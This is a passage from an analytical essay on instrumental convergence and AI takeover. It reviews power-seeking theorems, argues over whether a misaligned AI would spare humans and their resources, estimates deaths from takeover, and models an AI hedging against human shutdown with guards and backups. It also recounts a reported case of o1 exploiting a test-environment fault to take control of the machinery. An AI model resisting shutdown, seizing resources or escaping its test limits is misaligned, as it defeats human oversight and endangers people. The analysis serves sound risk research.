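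Very crude decision-makers can be retargetable. One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples has a dial numbered 1 to 6 and chooses the ghost at 1 and survival at every other number. An agent that heads for the ghost whatever its settings is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Turner and Tadepalli also consider agents trained on Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores a temple and collects items, with rewards for the items held at the end. The first room contains a key, and a sword lies further on. They argue that if a capable agent stays in the first room, it must get more reward for the key than for the sword, so exchanging the two rewards would make it leave to get the sword. DQN, an older training algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room under any such rewards, so changing them cannot retarget it. They expect better algorithms to be more retargetable,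 since a useful algorithm can train agents for many different tasks. They infer, partly through what they call speculation, that sufficiently advanced training would produce power-seeking agents for most reward settings.

The conclusion depends heavily on what the settings control. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If the settings determine only which of five actions the agent picks, then under most settings it picks something else and the player dies. If they determine how the agent ranks final outcomes, then under most settings it climbs down, because a living player can reach many more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli think agents that choose directly among actions are less worrying, but also less useful.

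An agent also gains no practical power from an option it can't find. Some policy always picks the winning lottery ticket, but that doesn't give a person the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues offer a second definition of power that depends on what the agent knows how to do. With random rewards between 0 and 1, an agent in a world with five final states has a power of 1/2 if it acts at random, 3/4 if it knows how to reach three of them, and 5/6 if it knows how to reach all five. By this measure, an AI that doesn't know how to refine copper ore gains little power from a copper mine until it learns.

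The goals of a trained AI are not a random sample, either. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that an agent has learned one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. They prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown if it has the choice in a new situation. For instance, a delivery robot that was rewarded for delivering parcels and never encountered an off switch could have learned a goal that favours allowing shutdown or one that favours preventing it. Training that included shutdowns would rule out some of those goals, so how well the result applies to a real system depends on how new the situation is.

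### From staying on to taking what people have

All these theorems are about a single agent, so people can appear only as part of the environment, for example as the reason that an action leads to shutdown. In the comparison that decides whether an AI shares, the theorems therefore bear most directly on the interference it expects from people. If most goals favour avoiding shutdown, those goals also give the AI a reason to stop people from shutting it down. The theorems bear on the value of people's resources only if those resources would let the AI reach more states.

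Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents that care enough about the future would tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of other agents around them. They add that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why power-seeking agents tend to disempower others. They cite earlier research that used a similar measure called empowerment, which in simple worlds depends on how many different states an agent can reach. In a two-player game, a player that tries to minimise a human's empowerment acts as an adversary, while one that tries to maximise it is helpful. But both players have goals about the human's options, so we can't infer from this research what an AI indifferent to those options would do.

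An AI can gain power without making people worse off. Suppose an AI and humanity share a world that could end up in any of nine states. Each side gives every state a random value between 0 and 1, and whichever side is in control picks its favourite, which is worth 0.9 to it on average. If the AI is in control, the value humans get depends on how its preferences relate to theirs.

| The AI's values | Humans' average if humans choose | Humans' average if the AI chooses |
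| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical to human values | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Unrelated to human values | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Exactly opposed to human values | 0.9 | 0.1 |

An indifferent AI belongs in the middle row, but 0.5 is probably too optimistic, because it depends on the assumption that humans could tolerate a typical state of the world. People need food, clean air and a narrow range of temperatures. If they could survive in only one of the nine states, an AI with unrelated values would choose that state one time in nine.

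When an AI takes rival resources from people, they can lose far more than it gains. Suppose there are ten building sites, and each side wants only to run one project on its most suitable site. If each site's suitability is a random number between 0 and 1, an AI with nine sites gets 0.9 on average and an AI with all ten gets about 0.91. By taking the tenth site from humans, the AI gains less than 0.01, while they lose an average of 0.5, which is everything they have. If the AI could use every site at once and had an insatiable goal, the tenth site might be worth as much to it as the first. An indifferent AI would take the site in either case if doing so had no downside, but in the first case even a small downside would stop it.

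### How strong are the biases?

Gallow doubts that random desires would lead an agent to acquire resources, but did find three weaker biases. An agent with random desires is more likely than chance to choose acts that leave less to luck, to keep its current desires in many decisions, and to choose acts that give it more choices later.

The bias against chance arises because the expected value of an act with many possible results averages the good and bad ones, so it is usually middling. An act with a nearly certain result is more often the best option, and also more often the worst. The effect can be modest. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the agent chooses its three options about 38, 33 and 29 per cent of the time.

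Gallow argues that none of these biases clearly favours removing humans. A world without people might be more predictable, but a plan to remove them would depend on their response, which might be very hard to predict. People might threaten an AI's desires or options, but they might also help it get what it wants and give it more decisions to make. A preference for more choices can even lead an agent to risk its survival. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and gets the same choice again each time it survives. All else equal, a randomly motivated agent is more likely to play, since playing can lead to further choices. Gallow also warns that one choice can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they rarely choose either.

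The reader had objected that Gallow's models contained nothing like gathering supplies, and proposed a model that did. The agent has a million time steps in which to make small changes to a world described by a thousand numbers. It can also spend time improving its technology or gathering resources, either of which gives it more control later. The reader expected nearly all random goals to favour doing this early. Gallow was unsure. More plans might begin that way, but those plans might also leave more to chance.

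The reader then suggested a fully predictable world in which the agent has the same number of actions with or without improved technology, so that neither of Gallow's biases would apply. The technology would only make each change ten times larger. The reader still expected most goals to favour improving it. Gallow had proved that a random set of desires is equally likely to favour either of any two complete plans, but it doesn't follow that the best plan is equally likely to start with any given action. If one plan starts with shutdown and nine start with toolmaking, either of any two plans might be equally likely to be the better one while the best of the ten starts with toolmaking nine times out of ten.

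The reader seems to be right, although the model is only a sketch and its result depends somewhat on how we choose the random goals. The model may also make investment look easier than it is, because no one else in it owns the resources or would object to the agent taking them.

### Which goals would people build?

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) argues that Turner and colleagues' result falls well short of showing that AI would disempower humanity. An AI might resist shutdown without wanting anything else that people have, for example by keeping a copy of itself on a rented server. To show that it would take over, one would also have to show that it regards disempowering everyone as necessary for staying on. Thorstad also points out that Turner and colleagues define power as being in a good position to achieve one's goals, so an AI that valued being off above everything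 else could seek power in this sense by switching itself off.

He also objects to counting goals without considering who chooses them. Suppose someone can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the moral values of those four acts would rank something other than helping highest, but that is no reason to expect a reasonably decent person to harm her. Similarly, we can infer little about an AI whose developers chose its goal carefully from the number of possible goals that favour avoiding shutdown.

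Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but say it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Krakovna and Kramar's result partly supports that worry, since a goal can fit everything the developers rewarded and still favour avoiding shutdown in a new situation. The result doesn't show how often real training would produce such a goal.

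One of Thorstad's objections is a thought experiment called Dreamland. It replaces the single shutdown state with a huge network of connected states that the agent can never leave. In each one, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by Turner and colleagues' theorem most goals favour going there. Turner and colleagues could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike, but then they could no longer use the number of states to argue that it would avoid shutdown. If they instead accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, developers can easily make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland.

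This is a strong objection to using the count as a forecast, because adding ways to count sheep changes the count without changing what any real AI wants. It is a weaker objection to the informal argument for instrumental convergence. An AI that wants paperclips in the outside world would get none in Dreamland, however many ways there were to count sheep there, so it would avoid Dreamland for the same reason it avoids shutdown.

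In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) relies on this kind of informal argument. But he takes seriously the possibility that developers could, without much difficulty, train AIs not to seek power in unintended ways if they actively tried, whereas no one was trying to do this as humans evolved.

Thorstad also objects that the theorems assume an AI clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to consider the reasons against doing so. Existing systems can reproduce many human moral judgments, and he thinks anyone who expects a far more capable AI to lack moral understanding or motivation has to argue for it. He is right to ask for an argument about motivation, but better moral understanding alone wouldn't make an indifferent AI safer, because it could know exactly why people object to losing their land and give their objections no weight.

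### When options can't be ranked by power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to defend what is right in the idea that agents tend to seek power. He notes that the earlier theorems make fairly specific assumptions about the agent's goals, such as that rewards add up over time, and about the situations it faces. He instead models an agent that moves through a decision tree of choices and chance events and may value the final outcomes in any way. He argues that power, on several definitions, is useful for most goals. He also proves that we often can't use this to predict which option an agent will choose, because we can't always say which option gives it more power without knowing something about its goals.

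For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an AI can either choose between two of them or take a gamble. The gamble gives it a 30 per cent chance of choosing among all ten and a 70 per cent chance of getting one at random.

| The AI's goal | Value of choosing between two | Value of the gamble | Goals that favour the gamble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | 1 if the good outcome is one of the two, otherwise 0 | 0.37 | 80% |
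| One outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 0.93 | None |

An AI with very particular tastes usually prefers the gamble, while an AI that only wants to avoid one disaster always prefers the sure choice. If we don't know which kind we have, we can't predict which option it will take.

The uncertainty almost disappears if the gamble offers near-absolute power. A gamble that always let the AI choose among all ten outcomes would be at least as good as the other option for every possible goal. With a 99 per cent chance of that choice, the AI might still do worse by gambling, but never by more than 0.01, and it might do much better. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An AI that people could still defeat would more often face choices like the original gamble, and we couldn't predict what it would choose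 from power alone.

An AI with absolute power could still choose an outcome in which humans keep their share, so what happens to them depends on its goal. Tarsney doesn't claim to defend the whole argument for catastrophe, and he is unsure how hard it will be to train undesirable tendencies out of AI systems.

### What a solvable model leaves out

A better theorem may not be able to fix these problems. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what a model would need to contain to test an argument that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction. They take no position on whether that claim is true. They compare the problem to testing an argument that a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model in which the Moon stands still can't test that argument, however precise it is in other respects.

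They argue that a model of extinction risk must meet several conditions.

- It can't treat human welfare as a basic ingredient, for instance by giving the AI two actions labelled "help" and "harm".
- The AI must be able to modify or dismantle nearly everything in the environment.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
- The AI must have at least one realistic way around restrictions, such as manipulating other agents, copying itself, disabling the mechanisms that restrain it, or using effects that its designers didn't know about.
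- The modellers must have at least tried to make the model resemble the real situation.

Pac-Man doesn't meet several of these conditions. The character can't take apart the maze, and no outcome in the game represents human extinction. That doesn't affect the theorem about keeping options open, but it matters a great deal if someone uses the game as evidence about what would happen to humanity.

Each condition makes a model more complicated. But to prove anything rigorously, experts must find nearly optimal strategies and show that they are nearly optimal. They can do that for simple Markov decision processes and some versions of poker, but not for the real world. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that the dynamics behind extinction risk might be undetectable with current scientific methods, whether or not the risk is real. If they are right, the lack of a convincing theorem is not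 much evidence that an AI would leave people their resources. Models too complicated to solve could still be useful for experiments.

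## Would sparing humans be cheap enough for an AI to do it?

Even a weak reason to leave people their share of resources might be enough if an AI lost almost nothing by doing so. How much it would lose depends on how far it has expanded. An AI confined to Earth competes with people for nearly everything it could use. An AI that can collect all the Sun's light would lose less than a billionth of it by letting Earth keep the sunlight it receives.

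### While the AI is confined to Earth

The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, roughly 1.5 per cent of the world's total. If an AI took over every data centre, more than 98 per cent of the world's electricity would still go to homes, factories, hospitals and railways. People also own the land and the factories that make chips. An AI relying on existing power stations would give up a quarter of its potential supply if it left people a quarter of the world's electricity.

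The AI could build its own power supply. Earth intercepts about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight, more than 50,000 times the world's electricity use. But solar panels take time to build, and in the meantime the quickest way to get more power might be to take it from people.

Heat sets another limit. Nearly all the energy a computer uses ends up as heat, and Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. The power it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so 1 per cent more heat makes the planet about a quarter of 1 per cent hotter, measured from absolute zero. That is roughly 0.7 °C. An AI would have to use nearly 400 times today's electricity, from a source such as nuclear fusion, to add that much. If it released as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun, the average surface temperature would rise from about 15 °C to nearly 70 °C. It could kill everyone that way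 without taking anything they own. (Solar panels on the ground do much less harm, because they mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway.)

Living matter also stores a lot of energy by Earth's standards. At Benson-Tilsen and Soares's figure of 100 million joules per square metre, all life on Earth holds about 5 × 10²² joules. That equals 500 years of the world's electricity, before any conversion losses. The Sun gives off the same amount in about an eighth of a millisecond.

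### When it can use the whole Sun

In 1960, the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with energy collectors, an arrangement now known as a Dyson sphere. Suppose an AI's collectors cover a sphere around the Sun at Earth's distance, d. To leave Earth its sunlight, the AI needs a gap the size of Earth's disc, which has an area of πR², where R is Earth's radius. The whole sphere has an area of 4πd², so the gap takes up this share of it:

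πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d²

Earth's radius is about 6.4 million metres and its distance from the Sun is about 150 billion metres, so it intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or 4.5 parts in ten billion.

That gap has to follow Earth around the Sun. If the AI left a fixed gap along Earth's whole orbit instead, the gap would be a ring 2πd long and 2R wide, with this share of the sphere:

(2πd × 2R) / 4πd² = R / d

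This comes to about 4 parts in 100,000, which is still small but more than 90,000 times as much as the moving gap. If the collectors were as close to the Sun as Mercury is, the AI would have to leave open a fixed ring covering about 0.7 per cent of the sphere to keep the Sun's whole disc visible from Earth. It could recover most of that light with more collectors farther out.

Sparing Earth would mainly delay an AI that goes on to other stars, because it would have to build more slowly or more carefully at first. Cosmologists estimate that a probe leaving now at close to the speed of light could reach galaxies up to about 16 billion light-years away, and that the expansion of the universe shrinks this distance by about one light-year a year. A year's delay therefore puts about 2 parts in ten billion of the reachable volume out of range, and a month's delay about 2 parts in a hundred billion.

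### A small price still needs a reason

Some people who are optimistic about AI argue that the solar system is so big that superintelligent AIs would have no use for Earth's resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky replied with a comparison to Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire with a fortune of about $170 billion. Earth receives about the same fraction of the Sun's light as $77 is of that fortune. Yudkowsky's point is that Arnault won't necessarily give a stranger $77 just because he can easily afford it, and a superintelligence likewise won't necessarily spare Earth its sunlight.

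An AI that leaves a gap in its solar collectors has slightly less energy for its other goals, and an indifferent AI has no reason to accept that loss. Yudkowsky adds that if an AI did care about people, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so all human bodies together need about 800 gigawatts, about 5 millionths of the sunlight that falls on Earth alone.

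Several readers pointed out that rich people do give away small shares of their wealth. One put Arnault's gifts to charity at around $100 million, more than a million times the $77 in the example. Yudkowsky had argued that Arnault spends money on things Arnault wants, and had said he wasn't denying Arnault's good works. Even if Arnault gave $77 each to causes chosen at random, he would run out of money after about two billion of them, and there are far more possible causes than that.

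Another reader thought it mattered that humans would be asking the AI to let them keep something they already had. Suppose Arnault took over a small company that had been earning its founder $77 a year, and the founder asked for a pension of the same amount. Arnault might well agree. This is a fairer comparison, but he would presumably agree out of decency or sympathy. The example suggests that a very slight motive could be enough when so little is asked, and Yudkowsky's argument covers only an AI with no such motive.

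His argument also has to explain why an AI would want all the Sun's light. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he writes, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. Some AIs might be content with a few gigawatts, but one that wanted more could still build the collectors. His example is o1, an OpenAI model that was supposed to break into a program in a security test and retrieve a hidden text. A fault in the test had kept the program from starting. The model scanned its surroundings, found another fault that gave it control of the test machinery, and started a new copy of the program with a command to print the text.

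The example supports his view that training on hard problems makes AIs persistent. It is weaker evidence about how many resources they would try to acquire, since o1 was finishing a limited task and used only what it needed.

### How little concern would be enough?

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that a truly indifferent AI would destroy all life on Earth. People would freeze once it had enclosed the Sun or taken it apart, even if it never went after their bodies. He compares people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car. Those that remain survive largely because some people like having horses around, and an AI that felt that way about humans would spare humans too.

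Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments that Soares should work out how much an AI would gain by killing people. He guessed that it would gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources. Most of that gain would come from expanding as fast as possible, which would wreck the human habitat. He thought that keeping Earth livable would delay the AI by something more like a month than a year. With so little to gain, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more to the AI than the resources, so the main question is whether it would have such a preference.

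A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. Christiano points out that most societies would spend much more than that on things like preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well, and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He doesn't know of any plausible account of AI psychology that would let us be confident an AI wouldn't care at all about the civilisation that created it.

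In a related exchange, he argued that humans are the only intelligent minds we have observed, and that they care a little about weaker creatures even though evolution did not specifically select for that concern. A mind with many varied preferences is more likely to have a little kindness among them, and a concern that uses a trillionth of an AI's resources would be too small for competition to eliminate. One example is weak evidence about minds in general, but it makes it hard to be nearly certain that an AI would have no concern at all, especially if it had learned from human writing and its developers had rewarded it for treating people well.

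Soares answered that he had only been discussing an AI with no concern for people. He believes that making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its values, is almost as hard as fully aligning it, meaning getting it to want what its developers intend. He isn't confident that humans would get nothing, and allows that they might end up with a small future on an asteroid or in an alien zoo. He hasn't thought much about which outcome is more likely, because he cares more about what happens to the rest of the universe.

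Christiano doesn't think people are safe just because sparing them would take few resources. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50 per cent, mostly for reasons other than indifference. One such reason is war between AIs. Suppose two rivals each double their industrial capacity every month, and one pauses for a month to protect Earth. It would end up with half its rival's capacity, although neither would have fallen behind if both had paused. He also thinks a relatively weak AI might kill many people to win or to carry out a threat.

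An AI might also have preferences that conflict with human survival, such as wanting to turn Earth in particular into a data centre. Or it might be impatient, in which case even a short delay to spare people could be a large sacrifice. If it discounted the future by 1 per cent a day, a month's delay would take away about a quarter of the value of everything that came afterward.

### Estimates of how many people would die

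Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to quantify these possibilities in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. If misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, he expects about half of all living people to die and puts the probability of human extinction at about 25 per cent. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. His estimates also count someone as dead if they are changed so drastically, without their informed consent, that they effectively become a different person.

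Greenblatt agrees with Soares that AIs with no motive to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. Like Christiano, he thinks that avoiding this would usually delay the AIs by less than a month and lose them well under a billionth of the resources they would eventually control. He also points out that an AI could save people without saving their surroundings. It might boil the oceans and keep everyone in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software, which he thinks might use only a trillionth of its resources.

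He thought there was about an 85 per cent chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared themselves or because others who cared would compensate them. But he thought there was about a 20 per cent chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. He worried about impatience, races between AIs, and the possibility that the AIs might never get around to it, since human organisations are bad at acting on tiny priorities unrelated to their main work, even when doing so would take very few resources. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 0.68, so he concluded that a small motive would exist and be enough in about 70 per cent of cases.

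After adjusting for the chance that AIs would care much more, or wouldn't want to expand quickly, he attributed about 15 percentage points of the extinction risk to industrial expansion. He attributed another 4 points to AIs that actively want to kill or alter people, and about 5 to killings during the takeover itself. Sparing people would take few resources, but that reduces only the risk from industrial expansion. An AI would need a much stronger motive to hold back if it thought killing most people would noticeably improve its chances of winning.

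One reader who shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions put the chance that AIs would care even a little about humans at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. The reader attributed only 1 percentage point of that to preferences the AI had picked up in training, reasoning that if developers had managed to give an AI genuine concern for humans, it probably wouldn't have taken over in the first place.

In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Greenblatt first put the chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people at 50 per cent, then at about a third, and later at perhaps 20 per cent. He became somewhat less optimistic again in the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, where he gave a 35 per cent chance that AIs would care enough about keeping humans alive for its own sake to spend more than one ten-billionth of their resources on it. None of these numbers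 comes from measurement, and they are mainly useful for showing which assumptions matter.

### A share of the AI's resources, or an amount?

One commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that caring slightly about something doesn't mean giving it a small share of one's resources. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of their fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI that gives up a billionth of the galaxies it could reach might lose an entire galaxy of a hundred billion stars, which it could value far more than Earth.

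The objection depends on how the AI's satisfaction grows with its resources. Suppose it has R galaxies, sparing people takes a fraction f of those galaxies, and it values human survival at w.

- If every galaxy is worth the same to it, it loses f × R by sparing people, so it spares them only if w is greater than f × R.
- If each doubling of its resources is worth the same to it, its satisfaction grows with the logarithm of R, and it loses about f however many galaxies it has. It spares them if w is greater than f.

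If f is one billionth, an AI that values every galaxy equally loses one galaxy's worth of value when there are a billion galaxies, and ten galaxies' worth when there are ten billion. An AI whose satisfaction grows with the logarithm of its resources loses a billionth of a unit in both cases.

Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant a willingness to give up something like a billionth or a trillionth of your resources, even after learning that you are extremely rich. He thinks this is a natural way to care, since even people who mostly judge actions by their consequences probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. But he accepts that an AI that cares only about how matter ends up arranged would probably not spare people, because it would have no reason to favour the existing arrangement.

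Another commenter estimated that, at the highest density of computation that might be achievable, the matter needed to keep one person comfortable for one second could perform as many calculations as all existing computers would in about 3 billion years. A third person observed that, by this reasoning, humans who thought carefully should also prefer a universe without biological humans, which very few people would accept. That may mean that human values aren't simple totals, but an AI's values still could be.

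### How much weight would an AI have to give humans?

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, derives a lower bound on how much an AI would need to care about humans to spare them. The bound comes from a larger bargaining model and applies once the AI needs nothing from people and they cannot make it worse off.

Resources total one unit. The AI produces k units of what it wants from each unit of resources it keeps. People need a share x to be as well off as they were before AI, which gives them a payoff of b. The AI gives a weight of α to the human payoff and 1 − α to its own output, so α is 0 for an AI indifferent to humans and 1 for an AI that cares only about them.

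If the AI keeps everything, people get nothing and the result is worth (1 − α)k to it. If it leaves people their share, the result is worth (1 − α)k(1 − x) + αb. Leaving the share is at least as good when

αb ≥ (1 − α)kx

The left side is what the AI gains through its concern for people, and the right side is the output it gives up. Solving for α gives

α ≥ kx / (kx + b)

In the formula Mohseni uses for computations, b is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632. The values of x and k below are illustrations.

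| Situation | x | k | Smallest α that is enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People need a quarter of all resources | 0.25 | 10 | 0.80 |
| The same, with a more productive AI | 0.25 | 1,000 | 0.9975 |
| People need a fixed ring of sunlight along Earth's orbit | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 | 0.064 |
| People need only the sunlight that falls on Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1,000 | 0.0000007 |

An AI confined to Earth would therefore spare people only if it cared about almost nothing else, while an AI that can use the whole Sun could spare them even if they made up less than a millionth of what it cared about. Christiano and Greenblatt see the problem roughly as the bottom row shows it.

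But the table keeps k at 1,000 while the total supply of resources grows. Suppose the AI produces 1,000 units from the sunlight that falls on Earth, and its output rises in proportion to the energy it has. With all of the Sun's energy, k would be about 2.2 trillion. Multiplying that by an x of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ gives 1,000 again, and the smallest sufficient α is 0.9994. People now need only a tiny share of the energy, but leaving it to them reduces the AI's output by as much as before. This is the commenter's point about the galaxy, and it is why Yudkowsky isn't reassured by the size of the Sun.

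The two camps therefore disagree about how fast k grows and about x, which depends on how far the AI has expanded and what people need to live well. If the AI's goal is satiable, or if each additional resource helps it less, k eventually grows more slowly than the AI's resources, and a slight concern for people can be enough for the AI to spare them. If the goal is insatiable and every unit of energy is as useful as the last, expansion alone doesn't reduce what the AI gives up by sparing people.

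Mohseni accepts that with growth, satisfying humans takes only a small share of resources, and that the premise that an AI's goals are insatiable could be false. In his working formula, if technology makes resources in human hands more productive at the same rate as it makes the AI more capable, the concern for humans required of an AI with full bargaining power stays below a fixed limit. He doubts that the two rates could match forever, because people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce those needs only so far.

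The exact numbers also depend on the units we use for the two payoffs. If we measured the human payoff in units a thousand times smaller, b would be 632 instead of 0.632. With x at 0.25 and k at 1,000, the smallest sufficient α would then be 0.28 instead of 0.9975, although nothing about the AI or the people would have changed. So an α of 0.9975 doesn't mean that an AI must be 99.75 per cent aligned. In any fixed units, the smallest sufficient α approaches 1 as kx grows without limit and approaches 0 as kx shrinks towards zero.

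### Concern for something that only resembles human welfare

The bound assumes that the AI cares about how people actually fare. Mohseni also finds that if it cares instead about a measurable stand-in for human welfare, the concern that counts in the bargain is smaller than it appears. For example, an AI that wants hospital patients to report no pain could give them good treatment or take away their means of complaining. However much weight it gave to the reports, it would protect patients only where treatment was the best way to improve the reports.

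Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something roughly like humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation of them. He compares this to people who want to preserve nature but, given enough power, might redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffered. They would sincerely care about nature, but many of the existing animals might not survive the changes. In the related exchange with Christiano, he added that there are many ways to satisfy a weaker creature's preferences. For example, an AI could grant people's wishes exactly as stated, which would turn out well only for the most careful people.

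Christiano had in mind a narrower concern, respect for what existing creatures want. An AI with that concern would have little reason to replace people with imitations, because the people would object. He thinks humans have a little of this respect. Soares doubts it, and suspects that people who met a young alien species would try to teach it friendship before they granted its wishes.

A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* pointed out that an AI that acts on very slight motives will act on other slight motives too. It might want to make Earth beautiful, cure cancer as thoroughly as possible, or fill the planet with intelligent life, and any of these could be fatal to the people living there. Greenblatt accepted that this could happen but noted that an AI could use Earth for something else and keep its inhabitants alive elsewhere with very few extra resources. His answer works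 if the AI also cares about those particular people. If it only wants there to be happy minds of some kind, it might prefer to make new ones, which could need far less food and space.

### Distant civilisations and simulations

An AI that didn't care about humans might still spare them if someone else would reward it for doing so. It could meet aliens who would give it something in return for having kept humans alive. Some writers also think it could make a kind of bargain with civilisations it will never contact. If the AI can work out what they want, and expects them to work out what it wants in the same way, each side might do the other a small favour.

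The reward could also come from humans. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, traces this idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson and also finds it in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Christiano describes a version in which humans who have built a safe AI run simulations of other AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated humanity, and give resources to those that behave kindly. An AI that really had defeated humanity couldn't rule out being in one of these simulations. Suppose it thought there was a one in a million chance that it was in one, and that kindness would then earn it a thousandth of what it could get from the real universe. Its expected reward for kindness would be a billionth of that amount, which is more than Greenblatt thinks it would lose by sparing people.

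Soares has argued that the prospect of a simulated reward for sparing humans won't save anyone. If humans rarely succeed in building a safe AI, few of them will ever be able to offer the reward. A simulated reward may also be worth little to an AI whose goal is to make paperclips in the real world. And whoever runs the simulations might reward something other than kindness to humans.

The same problem arises with aliens. Another commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* suggested that some aliens might offer more for humans in suspended animation, or in a zoo, than for humans free to run their own lives. An AI could store a scan of everyone's brain and wait for offers. In the same discussion, Greenblatt put the chance that trades like these would give an AI enough reason to keep humans alive at about 75 per cent, provided the AI cared about such trades and nobody else was offering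 more for a different outcome.

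## Is human unpredictability a cost to an AI?

An AI that would lose almost nothing by leaving people their sunlight could still have a reason to act against them, because they might switch it off, change its goal or build a competitor. It also can't be sure which of these they will try. The harm that people do on average is separate from the AI's uncertainty about what they will do, and either can occur without the other. For example, a tide that floods a road at a known hour every day does predictable damage, while hardly anyone minds being unable to predict what their neighbour will have for breakfast.

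### Harm and uncertainty

Suppose a plan is worth 100 units to an AI. In one case, people will certainly take 5 of those units. In another, there is a 5 per cent chance that they will stop the plan, and otherwise they will leave it alone. The AI's expected loss is 5 units in both cases, so only the uncertainty differs.

A risk-neutral AI cares only about the average, so it is indifferent between losing 5 of its 100 units for certain and taking a 5% chance of losing all 100. A risk-averse AI prefers the certain loss. Say its satisfaction is the square root of the number of units it gets. The certain loss leaves it with a satisfaction of √95, or about 9.75. The gamble gives it 0.95 × √100 = 9.5 on average, the same as it would get from 90.25 units for certain. The uncertainty is therefore as bad for the AI as losing 95 − 90.25 = 4.75 units, on top of the 5 units of expected harm.

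Some AIs would prefer a gamble to a sure loss. If an AI's goal needs at least 96 units and anything less is useless, a sure loss of 5 guarantees failure, while a gamble might leave it with enough.

| The AI | 5 units lost for certain | 5% chance of losing everything | What it prefers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk-neutral | Worth 95 | Worth 95 | Neither |
| Square-root satisfaction | Worth 95 | Worth 90.25 | The certain loss |
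| Needs at least 96 units | Fails | Succeeds 95% of the time | The gamble |

An AI can also be risk-neutral about its goal but risk-averse about resources. Suppose it wants to cure as many patients as possible, and it starts with those who need the least medicine. Each extra crate of medicine then cures fewer people than the one before. The AI would rather have 50 crates for certain than an even chance of 100 or none, even though it cares only about the average number of cures.

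### Preparing before it knows

Uncertainty can leave even a risk-neutral AI worse off if it has to prepare before it knows what people will do. Suppose it has two supply lines, each worth 10 units, and people will cut one of them. Guarding a line uses 1 unit and keeps that line safe. If the AI knows which line people will cut, it guards only that one and keeps 19 units. If it doesn't know, its best option is to guard both, which leaves it with 18.

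In decision theory, the value of information is the most that an agent should give up to learn something before it chooses. This value depends on how many resources it would need to prepare for every possibility.

| Cost of guarding a line | Result if the AI knows which line | Best average result if it doesn't | Value of information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 19 | 18 | 1 |
| 5 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
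| 9 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| 12 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Knowing which line to guard is most useful to the AI when guarding that line is well worth the resources but guarding both would take too many. If guards take few resources, the AI can guard both lines and has little need to know. If guards take more resources than a line is worth, the AI wouldn't use them even if it knew which line to guard.

Now suppose each guard takes 1 unit again, and the AI could prevent people from cutting any line. It would end up with 20 units instead of 18, so it should give as much as 2 units for that. Uncertainty accounts for only one of those units, which the AI would save if a spy told it which line to guard. It would still need the other unit for a guard as long as people cut lines, however well it predicts them.

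Preparation can also be flexible. If one guard could reach either line after an attack had started, the AI would need only that guard, and would end up with 19 units without having to predict the attack. Backups can similarly reduce the loss from a shutdown. An AI with a 10 per cent chance of losing 100 units has an expected loss of 10, but a backup that let it recover 90 of them would reduce its expected loss to 1. So an AI that finds people hard to predict can often protect itself without taking anything from them.

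### The chance that humans build a rival

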